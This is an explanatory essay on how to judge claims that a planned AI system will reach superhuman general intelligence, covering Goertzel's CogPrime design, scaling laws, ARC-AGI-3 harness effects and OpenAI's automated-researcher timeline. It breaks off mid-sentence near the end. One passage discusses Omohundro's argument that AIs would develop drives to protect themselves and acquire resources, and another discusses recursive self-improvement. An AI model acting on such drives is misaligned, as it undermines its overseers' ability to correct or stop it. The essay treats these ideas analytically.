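# Engineering arguments that a planned AI system will reach superhuman general intelligence, and how to judge their formal support

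## What developers claim and what would count as formal support

An engineering argument for advanced AI uses a system's design, resources or measured progress to argue that building the system will produce a stated level of ability. The founders of AI research were already aiming for machines with human-like general intelligence in the mid-1950s, and later researchers with the same aim have had to explain why their own plans should succeed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has been unusually frank about how much of his explanation is conviction rather than argument.

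In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel debated Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel was a leader of OpenCog, an open-source software framework in which he and his colleagues were building CogPrime, their design for a thinking machine. At the end of the debate, he wrote that he had a "strong intuition" that OpenCog could become a human-level general intelligence, and a benevolent one if people raised it properly, but that he could not fully justify this. He could fully argue only that it "seems plausible" that a complete OpenCog might show human-level or greater intelligence on feasible hardware.

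Goertzel saw the same gap between conviction and argument among Muehlhauser's colleagues, who felt strongly that advanced AGI would be deadly but whose arguments, in his view, showed only that it might plausibly be. He also observed that the gap does developers little harm, because a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, while stopping somebody else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That is a fair description of how projects begin, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the prediction is true.

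An intuition can be good evidence. A structural engineer who glances at a drawing and distrusts a beam has usually seen many beams, including some that failed. Goertzel had no comparable experience, because nobody had ever finished a system like the one he was designing. In a 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, he described refining the same design since about 1996, prototyping it at a company with a 45-person AGI research team, and examining himself for wishful thinking. That work could teach him which components were hard to write, but not how the finished system would behave. He estimated that maybe 40 percent of the design had been implemented, and remarked that 40 percent of a brain does not give 40 percent of a brain's function.

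In the same post, Goertzel acknowledges that his 900-page book on the design contained no "iron-clad irrefutable argument" that the project would succeed, only a careful qualitative argument together with formal treatments of various components. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed account of the design by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, likewise offers "a qualitative argument". The mathematics in such works covers only the components, and Goertzel argues in words that together they would produce a mind as capable as a person's. A reader who sees many pages of mathematics may easily assume that it also supports this conclusion.

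### Three claims in one sentence

Human-level AGI means a system that does about as well as people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) lists tests for it, such as passing as a person in conversation, graduating from an online university, or publishing original science papers. Goertzel had discussed these tests with co-authors in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). Superhuman general intelligence means performance well above the best people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it is superhuman in only one field. Passing the tests on Goertzel's list wouldn't qualify a system either, since many people graduate from universities and publish papers.

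Goertzel's cautious 2012 sentence contains three separate claims. "Feasible" hardware means developers can build the system with the resources they have. "Human-level" means the system, once built, will match people. "Or greater" means it will surpass them, either by itself or through successors. Any of these claims can be false while another is true. A team might complete the design on budget and get a program that falls short of human level. A design might reach human level only on a computer that nobody can afford. A system might match people and then stop improving.

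Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the rest, as Goertzel's 2010 budget illustrates. He wanted about $5 million a year for 33 people over five years, $25 million in all, though he thought the work might take anywhere from three to eight years. The goal was an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's abilities in a robot body or a virtual world. The budget is relevant to whether a team could build such a system, but not to whether it would develop further. Goertzel told a commenter that getting from the toddler to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer. The 2012 overview rests its case for the design on fourteen key claims, one of which is that a sufficiently advanced system "should be able to radically self-improve".

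Since all three claims must hold for the full conclusion, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{built, human-level, beyond}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{human-level} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{beyond} \mid \text{human-level})$$

Someone who assigns the three claims probabilities of 80, 50 and 50 percent (invented figures) gives the conclusion a 20 percent chance, even though they didn't consider any single step unlikely.

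Developers argue in five main ways that a planned AI system will reach superhuman general intelligence. In an argument from design, they claim that the system's parts, working together, supply everything that general intelligence requires. In an argument from a theorem, they apply a mathematical proof about ideal agents to a machine. In an argument from computing power, they claim that enough arithmetic, often compared with an estimate for the brain, will produce the ability. In an argument from measured trends, they extend a line through the past scores of AI systems until it passes the human level. In an argument from self-improvement, they claim that AI systems will take over making better AI systems, and that each generation will speed up the next.

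### Four grades of support

An argument has formal support if it is backed by a proof, or by an explicit model with stated assumptions and a stated error. Most arguments for a planned AI system combine formal support with other kinds.

1. An unconditional proof derives its result from accepted axioms and definitions alone. Example: Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.
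2. A conditional theorem is a proved statement that holds only if its stated assumptions hold. Example: Cox's theorem, by which anyone whose degrees of belief obey certain rules of consistency must reason according to probability theory.
3. A fitted model with stated error is a formula whose constants come from data, together with a record of how far its predictions miss. Example: a curve through the results of small AI models that predicts a larger model's result to within a known margin.
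4. Expert judgement is the opinion of a knowledgeable person who cannot show a derivation. Example: Goertzel's bet in 2010 that his team could have the toddler in five years.

Nobody should ask a developer for an unconditional proof that a machine will surpass people. No one can prove from axioms alone how a physical object will behave, whether it is a bridge, an aircraft or an AI system. The proof also needs at least one premise about the world, which makes it conditional on that premise.

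The value of a conditional theorem then depends on whether real machines meet its assumptions. Goertzel himself raised this objection in Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). One of Cox's rules requires that different routes to the same conclusion always give the same estimate of its truth. Goertzel argued that only a mind with unlimited computing capacity could manage this, so the theorem is irrelevant to real reasoners except as inspiration. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal of probability theory, and that science works better than faith because it approximates that ideal better. He may be right about science, but the theorem describes a reasoner that follows the rules exactly, and it doesn't show how well one that follows them only partly will perform. Finding that out requires measurement, which makes the support empirical.

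Some arguments look like conditional theorems but are expert judgements in if-then form. In *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel wrote that if each part of his design did roughly what he expected, the complete system "should lead to human-level AGI". Even if every part did so, the conclusion might not follow, because nobody had proved that working parts would together produce a working mind. In a theorem, the assumptions may be doubtful, but the conclusion must follow from them.

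The four grades rank conclusions by the kind of support they have, not by whether they are true. An expert can be right without a derivation. In engineering, including flight, a well-tested model fitted to data is often more useful than a theorem whose assumptions no machine meets.

### Why an aircraft designer can calculate lift

Engineers predict the performance of any new aircraft while they are still designing it. The basic equation for lift, as NASA's *Interactive Performance Prediction* gives it, is

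$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\, C_L\, \rho\, V^2 A$$

where $L$ is the lift, $\rho$ the density of the air, $V$ the speed of the air over the wing, $A$ the wing's area and $C_L$ the lift coefficient, a single number that stands for the complicated effects of the wing's shape and angle. NASA's replica of the Wright brothers' 1900 glider weighs 60 pounds, has 170 square feet of wing and flies in air of about 0.00237 slugs per cubic foot. Suppose that the lift coefficient at some angle is 0.5, a value picked here for illustration. Setting $L$ to 60 pounds and solving for $V$ gives about 24 feet per second, so the glider will rise in a wind of roughly 17 miles an hour. Anyone can do this sum before the glider exists.

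Theory gives the form of the lift equation but, for most shapes, not the coefficient. Engineers usually find the coefficient by measuring the lift on a model in a wind tunnel and dividing by the other terms in the equation. They can then use it for a different size, speed or altitude, within known limits. According to NASA's guide to the lift coefficient, the tunnel and the flight must have the same Mach number, which is the speed relative to the speed of sound, and the same Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity. For example, a coefficient measured at 200 miles an hour is wrong at twice the speed of sound.

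The Wright brothers overestimated the lift of their 1901 glider because they used bad constants. According to NASA's account of their wing designs, they used a value of 0.005 for the pressure of moving air on a flat plate, when the right value is about 0.0033. They designed the glider to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, but it could barely lift itself, and only at a much steeper angle than planned. The pressure constant explains part of the shortfall, since correcting it lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to about 165. The brothers had also borrowed lift coefficients from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, which were correct for his short, elliptical wings but not for long, thin, rectangular ones. So they built a wind tunnel, tested more than fifty models and used their own measurements in the same equation to design their 1902 aircraft.

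Because the Wright brothers had predicted a number, even a wrong prediction was useful to them. When the result fell short, they knew something in the equation was wrong and could check its terms one at a time. They could not have done this with a claim like "It seems plausible that the glider will fly."

### What an AI designer can calculate

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. For a language model, the training program takes a passage of text and has the model assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). It then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually follows would have got a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Loss measures the remaining error. For each token,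 it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics problems with known answers.

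AI designers do have something like a lift equation, for loss. Researchers call it a scaling law, and its most common form, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it out, is

$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. Researchers find the five constants by training a series of smaller models and fitting the curve to the results. The constant $e$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would shrink the middle term by about 19 percent. A developer can use the fitted curve to estimate a model's loss before training it, which is a real engineering prediction of the fitted-model grade.

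But developers promise abilities, not lower loss on next-token prediction, so a second relation has to connect loss to ability. Researchers disagree about how reliable that relation is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes abilities that stay flat across small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. A better scoring rule can reduce this problem but not remove it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of the scaling laws fitted to particular tasks extrapolate reliably. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss, and reports accurate predictions on several popular benchmarks.

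The two results are compatible, because the favourable one concerns existing benchmarks that have scores to fit. AI has no settled equivalent of the Mach and Reynolds numbers, which designers use to judge when a measurement on a small model carries over to a large one. The mix of training data is one candidate. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities, even with different architectures, so long as the data mix stays fixed. Yet Liu and colleagues, whom *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also cites, showed that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. After the long first stage of training on raw text, developers also train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that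 this later training can shift the model's scores a good deal while the compute of the first stage stays the same.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that researchers are assembling a "learning mechanics", a theory that would let them calculate important properties of a network's training and performance from first principles, much as physicists do for moving bodies. The paper presents a mature version of this theory as still to come.

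Even a mature method of predicting loss would not be enough to calculate in advance that a system will be superhuman. The developer would also need the human level on the same scale as the prediction. A glider's builder can compare its lift with its weight because both are measured in pounds. But loss measures prediction error, and there is no accepted way to convert it to the level of a competent adult, let alone to a level above the best scientists.

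## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can yet calculate in advance whether an AI system will surpass people, so critics have to compare the developer's claim with what the system eventually does. This comparison tests the claim only if the claim rules out some possible results. "Our system will be generally intelligent" rules out very little, because the developer can call almost any versatile program generally intelligent.

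*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) sets out a procedure for making such claims testable. A critic classifies the claim and the reasoning behind it, restates the claim so that some observation could refute it, and looks for unstated assumptions. If the claim extends a historical trend, the critic also asks whether the trend would have held if history had gone slightly differently.

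### Types of prediction and types of reasoning

Armstrong and colleagues divide predictions about AI into four types:

- A timeline attaches a date to an outcome. Example: an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.
- A scenario claims that certain conditions will lead to a certain outcome. Example: if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment.
- A plan claims that anyone who carries out a particular project will reach a particular goal. Example: a team that records the structure of someone's brain in enough detail, and runs a software copy of it, will have a working AI.
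- An issue or metastatement concerns an obstacle to AI, or the field as a whole. Example: nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

They also list six methods by which people arrive at predictions.

| Method | How the predictor reaches the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from its causes | The lift equation |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining it | Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip |
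| Outside view | Groups the case with similar ones and expects the same pattern | Expecting AI to improve exponentially because chips and hard drives did |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts | Arguing that a program that only manipulates symbols cannot understand them |
| Expert judgement | Fills gaps in the reasoning with a specialist's experience | An AI researcher's belief that a design will work |
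| Non-expert judgement | Fills the gaps with an outsider's opinion | A famous physicist's date for AGI |

Most predictions combine several methods, and a strong method can make a weak one harder to notice. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to find the year. Moore's law supports only the year in which computers will reach that speed. The claim that this speed is enough for AI is the expert's judgement, and the smooth trend in chips doesn't make it more reliable.

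The reliability of that judgement depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and colleagues cite James Shanteau's research on expertise, which found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with feedback and poorly at unique tasks without it. Predicting the first AGI is a unique task without feedback. Experts can improve their chances by breaking the question into smaller ones, some of which may resemble problems they have solved before.

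### Why "this design will work" is a conditional prediction

A developer who says a planned design "will work" is claiming that if somebody builds it, the result will have the promised ability. Goertzel's claim for CogPrime has this form, so it isn't refuted just because no CogPrime system has matched human intelligence, unless somebody has built the whole design.

This is fair to Goertzel, but it also lets any developer excuse each disappointing version by saying that the team left out an essential component or ran out of money. To prevent this, a developer can state in advance what would count as carrying out the plan, including the components, the hardware, the time and the final test. Goertzel's 2010 budget supplies several of these. A sponsor who funded the project could then test a claim such as "If 33 people spend five years and $25 million building CogPrime, the system will match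 a typical three-year-old on a named set of preschool tests."

The most famous plan in the field, the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, was better specified than many later ones, but it didn't define success. Four scientists proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's predictions to have been very wrong, since all these tasks turned out much harder than the organisers expected. Yet the organisers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, so they could have pointed to almost any useful program written that summer and claimed success.

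### Finding the hidden assumptions

Some arguments seem to contain no testable prediction. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could hold a perfect conversation in Chinese without understanding it. He explicitly put no limit on what such a computer could do, so no test of its performance could prove him wrong. But Searle also believed that brains produce real understanding and programs don't. Armstrong and colleagues reason that if understanding makes intelligent behaviour easier to achieve, a team that builds with brain-like components should be more likely to succeed than an equally good team that writes ordinary software. Searle might reject this prediction, so a critic should choose the most reasonable testable version of an argument rather than the easiest to refute.

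The next step is to ask what else must be true for the prediction to hold. The Dartmouth organisers had access to machines like the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. For such a machine to think, most of the processing in a human brain had to be unnecessary for thought. The organisers also seem to have assumed that whatever people find hard is hard for machines. Computers were already doing difficult mathematics, so they had little reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be far harder. Neither assumption was foolish in 1955, but writing them down would have shown readers what to doubt.

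Another common gap is between showing that a system could do something and claiming that it would. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a system could develop these drives, since each would help it reach its goal, but they test the stronger claim that it very probably would by looking at how people behave. Many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational, so Omohundro must also assume that advanced AIs would differ from them. Developers of AGI likewise need a further assumption when they show that a design could improve itself and conclude that it will.

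Trends are harder to examine because they often come without any stated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing them with a counterfactual resiliency check, in which one imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would still have held. They apply it to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the timing of past revolutions, such as the farming and industrial revolutions, to estimate when the next one would come. One can easily imagine the ancient Greeks starting an industrial revolution, or Europe having little coal and starting much later. If those dates could easily have been different, the pattern they form is weak evidence for the date of the next revolution.

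Moore's law does better on this check. It is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped chips from improving as long as technological civilisation continued. But Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, which suggests that the law may depend on a competitive market. The check therefore reveals an assumption that a forecaster can state and monitor.

The check is limited because nobody can rerun history and people disagree about what could easily have happened. Armstrong and colleagues offer it as a new and unrefined way to locate disagreements, and it cannot prove that a trend will continue. It is still useful for AI. For example, if a trend in test scores depended on investors spending more every year, extending that trend only predicts what will happen if they keep doing so.

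### How the definition of AGI changes the date

A prediction can't be tested if people disagree about what it predicts, even if it has no hidden assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

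These two milestones sound nearly the same, but their forecast dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require deployment in the economy as well as ability, which would explain some delay, but 69 years seems too long for deployment alone to explain. They also report that framing a question about the same milestone differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. A developer who cites "the expert forecast for AGI" can therefore choose between very different dates without misquoting anyone.

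The forecasting site Metaculus sets detailed conditions for when a "weak" or a "strong" AGI has arrived. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on such thresholds fell from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even where the conditions include robotics. This is much sooner than 2047, but the difference can't be attributed to the definition alone, because different people made the forecasts at a different time. Sarma and colleagues also found that experts with similar training, looking at the same data, often disagree even when they share a definition.

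One definition of AGI, close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter, is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had learned most jobs from an enormous amount of training data, but needed just as much again to learn a new one, would meet the first definition but not the second.

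Either definition must be turned into tasks and scores before it can be tested. Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* lists seven desirable properties for such a test: fitness, breadth, specificity, low cost, simplicity, range and task focus. Fitness means that succeeding at the test solves the problem people care about. Counting injuries to measure a company's safety lacks fitness, because the easiest way to get a perfect score is for no employee to do any work. The low-cost requirement rules out a mathematical definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's success over every computable environment, because nobody can compute that average.

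ARC Prize's own test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how hard it is to have all seven properties at once. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The test gives a precise score and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a person needs, which fits ARC Prize's definition well. But the test is not broad. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. The score also lacks range, because a system at 100 percent cannot score higher, however much it improves.

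Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people may later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. The two organisations could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

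### How the test conditions change the score

On launch day, ARC Prize published headline scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it retains from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

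ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

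The headline scores also come from different rows. Changing the harness added about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

Both conditions have a reasonable defence. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI had already objected to it in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official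 leaderboard. People don't forget their train of thought after every move, so the adapter may allow a fairer comparison with a human player, but it is a poor basis for comparing Astra with a model that played without one.

Many people made that comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 percent spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

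A testable prediction has to specify the harness, and preferably a limit on cost. If somebody had predicted in the spring that an AI would score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September, Astra's results would have made the prediction true with one harness and false with the other. A prediction also has to specify which people the AI is compared with. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But that baseline is the median among players who completed the level, and the players came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Beating it shows that Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player, but not how Astra compares with the best.

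### A worked example: OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). The claim is both a timeline, because it has a date, and a plan, because it depends on OpenAI continuing the work. Its support is mainly expert judgement, with internal measurements of how much the company's researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed.

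OpenAI's target date is clear to within a month, but its term "automated AI researcher" is vague. OpenAI describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It doesn't specify how much supervision the system would need, which research it would do or how often it would succeed. Journalists have interpreted the term differently. When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, The Information described systems that could do "more advanced AI research" than an intern. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the term to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. Fortune (2026) went further and described a system that could set its own research questions. A system could therefore meet The Information's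 description without meeting Fortune's.

OpenAI's earlier goal shows why this matters. The company had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced on time that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October, agents were completing 35 percent of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range on their own. The company can therefore truthfully say that its system carries out such tasks, even though it usually fails to do so without help.

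A testable version of the 2028 goal needs a pass mark and an outside judge. The numbers here are invented, but they show the form:

> By 31 March 2028, OpenAI will have a system that can plan experiments, run them and write up the results for each of 20 open research problems in deep learning and alignment. Outside researchers will choose the problems. Supervisors may stop an unsafe experiment but may not suggest ideas or repair mistakes. A team of OpenAI's researchers will work on the same problems with the same computing budget. Judges who don't know which results came from the system will rate its work at least as highly as the team's on 10 or more of the problems.

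The prediction would be false if the system did worse than the team on 11 problems, or if the date passed and OpenAI had no system to enter. However, OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds the safety risk unacceptable. If it stopped in 2027 for that reason, it would miss its date, but nobody would have learned whether the plan would have worked. Anyone recording the prediction should therefore score the date and the plan separately.

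Even complete success would not amount to superhuman general intelligence, since the system would only have matched a team of researchers in one field. To get that far, a developer needs at least these further premises:

1. The automated research produces better AI models, and not merely more code and more experiments. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.
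2. Each improved model is enough of an improvement as a researcher to find the next advance, even if the remaining advances are harder to find.
3. Nothing else holds the process back. OpenAI names computing power as one limit that may become more important, and the tasks that agents do worst as another.
4. The improvements extend to nearly all intellectual work, including fields where it is difficult to check whether an answer is right.
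5. Ability in those fields continues to rise after it reaches the level of the best people.
6. People allow the process to continue. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors, and that a rapid version is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

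## Checking an argument from the system's design

OpenAI can back its forecast with some measurements of systems it already runs. A developer who argues from design can make a forecast before there is anything to measure, by describing the parts of a planned system and explaining why together they should amount to a mind. Goertzel did this for CogPrime in unusual detail. He listed the claims that connect the parts to human-level intelligence and later tried to express the most important one mathematically.

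### Six kinds of memory

In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) hypothesized that AI research had not yet produced human-like general intelligence because no known algorithm could do it alone and nobody had combined several in the right way. His proposal for combining them, CogPrime, is a cognitive architecture, a design that divides the work of a mind among parts and specifies how they interact. It borrows from psychology the idea that people have several kinds of memory, but it is not a model of the brain.

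| Memory | What it holds | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which reason from uncertain premises |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things, written as small programs | MOSES, which evolves programs by keeping and varying the best ones |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | A simulation engine, much like the physics software in a video game |
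| Attentional | What deserves computing time and storage | ECAN, which passes "importance" between items like money |
| Intentional | Goals and subgoals | PLN and ECAN together |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and movements | A separate deep-learning system, such as one called DeSTIN |

Much of this knowledge goes into the AtomSpace, a network in which nodes represent things or ideas and links represent relations between them. Each item has a probability, a measure of the supporting evidence, and ratings of its short-term and long-term importance. In one of Goertzel's examples, a link records that he is incompetent in the context of golf.

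The processes work together on rules of the form "in this context, this procedure will achieve this goal". If a virtual dog wants to please an owner who is holding a stick and saying "fetch", it has the context and the goal, and MOSES searches for the procedure. If the dog wants food and knows that begging sometimes works, PLN looks for a suitable context, such as a friendly person.

When any of the processes works alone, the number of possibilities it must consider grows too fast. For example, a reasoning program that can choose among ten steps at every point may need to find the one chain of ten steps, out of 10 billion, that reaches the answer. If better guidance narrows the choice to five steps at every point, only about 10 million chains remain, which a computer can search quickly. Cognitive synergy is Goertzel's hypothesis that the processes can give one another such guidance when one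 gets stuck.

He illustrates it with a robot in a preschool that must predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN applies the rules it has and reaches no confident conclusion. It then gives MOSES lists of people who did and didn't become regulars, and MOSES searches for a program that tells them apart. It might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo rather than a tie, but PLN can infer that both are fancy dress and extend the rule to him.

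The same exchange can spread mistakes. If all the men in ties had been inspectors who needed to come only once, MOSES's rule would be an accident of the sample, and PLN would wrongly extend it to tuxedos. PLN keeps track of how much evidence supports each belief, which should limit the spread of such mistakes. Only an experiment can show how well it does so when many processes exchange conclusions.

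### What the fourteen claims establish

Goertzel condensed his case into fourteen key claims. The labels in the right-hand column are not his, but they follow his wording.

| No. | Claim, in brief | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system can achieve general intelligence by using perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve its goals | Sufficiency |
| 2 | It should handle different kinds of memory in different but compatible ways | Importance |
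| 3 | The processes for each memory should help one another past bottlenecks (cognitive synergy) | Importance |
| 4 | It should store knowledge both in single places and as patterns spread across the network | Importance |
| 5 | It should have senses and movements roughly like a person's | Importance |
| 6 | Its developers can raise it along a path like a human child's | Good choice |
| 7 | They should teach it through a mix of free exploration, imitation, reward, correction and language | Good choice |
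| 8 | They can start it off with existing language software | Good choice |
| 9 | Given all this and a suitable environment, complex structures such as a model of itself should emerge | Outcome |
| 10 | Nine technical choices, including PLN, MOSES and ECAN, are good ones | Good choice |
| 11 | It should recognise large-scale patterns in itself and store them | Importance |
| 12 | All its processes should favour simplicity | Importance |
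| 13 | With a sensible goal system, it should be able to behave more ethically than any human | Outcome |
| 14 | Once advanced enough, it should be able to improve itself radically | Outcome |

A reader who accepts these claims, Goertzel writes, "should probably accept" that the CogPrime approach is a viable one. Viable is a modest word, and it falls well short of a prediction that the finished system will match people. To reach that prediction, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

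1. A system that predicts which actions will achieve its goals can be generally intelligent (claim 1).
2. On affordable hardware, such a system needs several kinds of memory, with processes that help one another (claims 2, 3, 4, 11 and 12).
3. CogPrime's components meet this need (claim 10).
4. If people place the system in a suitable environment and teach it well, the structures of a human-level mind will emerge (claims 5 to 9).
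5. Therefore a completed and educated CogPrime system will reach human level.

Ten of the fourteen claims are only that some feature is important or that some method is a good choice. A designer could be right about all ten and still build a system that fails. A team could choose an excellent engine, gearbox and wheels for a car, then discover that the engine produces more force than the gearbox can take. Similarly, a list of mental functions with a good program for each doesn't show that the programs will work together, and Claim 3 is only that it is important that they do.

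The argument therefore depends mostly on claim 9, the least definite of the technical claims. Goertzel says that PLN and his pattern-finding methods won't necessarily produce an orderly hierarchy of concepts, but very likely will if the environment is hierarchical. He doesn't say how rich the environment must be, how long the education will take, or how anyone could tell halfway through whether the right structures were forming.

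Goertzel compares the components to the organs of a body, which evolved to work closely together. The comparison explains why synergy would be valuable. But evolution took a very long time to produce that cooperation, discarding combinations that didn't work, whereas CogPrime's designers have to find a working combination themselves. Goertzel attributes earlier failures to incorrect integration, but that explanation would also fit a failure of CogPrime.

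Later developments have weakened the evidence for claim 2. In 2012, Goertzel thought that decades of practical AI work strongly suggested that one memory structure could not handle everything well. Large language models have since learned both facts and skills in a single set of parameters. This doesn't refute Goertzel, who allowed that a single approach was possible in principle but thought it inefficient. Some separate memory also seems to help. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. But that setup only adds a record of recent reasoning to a neural network, so it gives little support to a design with six kinds of memory and a special process for each.

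### What the mathematics covers

In a footnote to the 2012 overview, Goertzel writes that an appendix to the book on CogPrime lists formal propositions and that, if they are true, the design is likely to succeed. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller titled one appendix "Propositions About Environments in Which CogPrime Components are Useful". They moved the appendices online because none was critical to understanding the book's key ideas.

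A list of propositions that can be proved or disproved is real progress over an intuition, but the argument stays open until somebody proves them. Showing that a system's components are useful also falls well short of showing that the system will reach human-level intelligence, just as brakes being useful on every road doesn't show that a particular car will finish a race.

The premise that most needs proof is synergy between the system's components. In the overview, Goertzel calls the synergies "absolutely critical" and expects the components to fail from combinatorial explosions without them. He also says that his reasons for believing in the synergies are essentially qualitative, and that his team had proved no theorems about them and had observed them only in simple cases.

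Six years later he tried to make the idea exact. Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, models a mind as a network that changes from one state to another as its processes act on it. A process is "stuck" if it can find no step that it is confident will probably lead to a state in which the system achieves its goals significantly better. It may then be best for the process to give some of its computing resources to another one. In simplified notation, he measures how stuck a process is by

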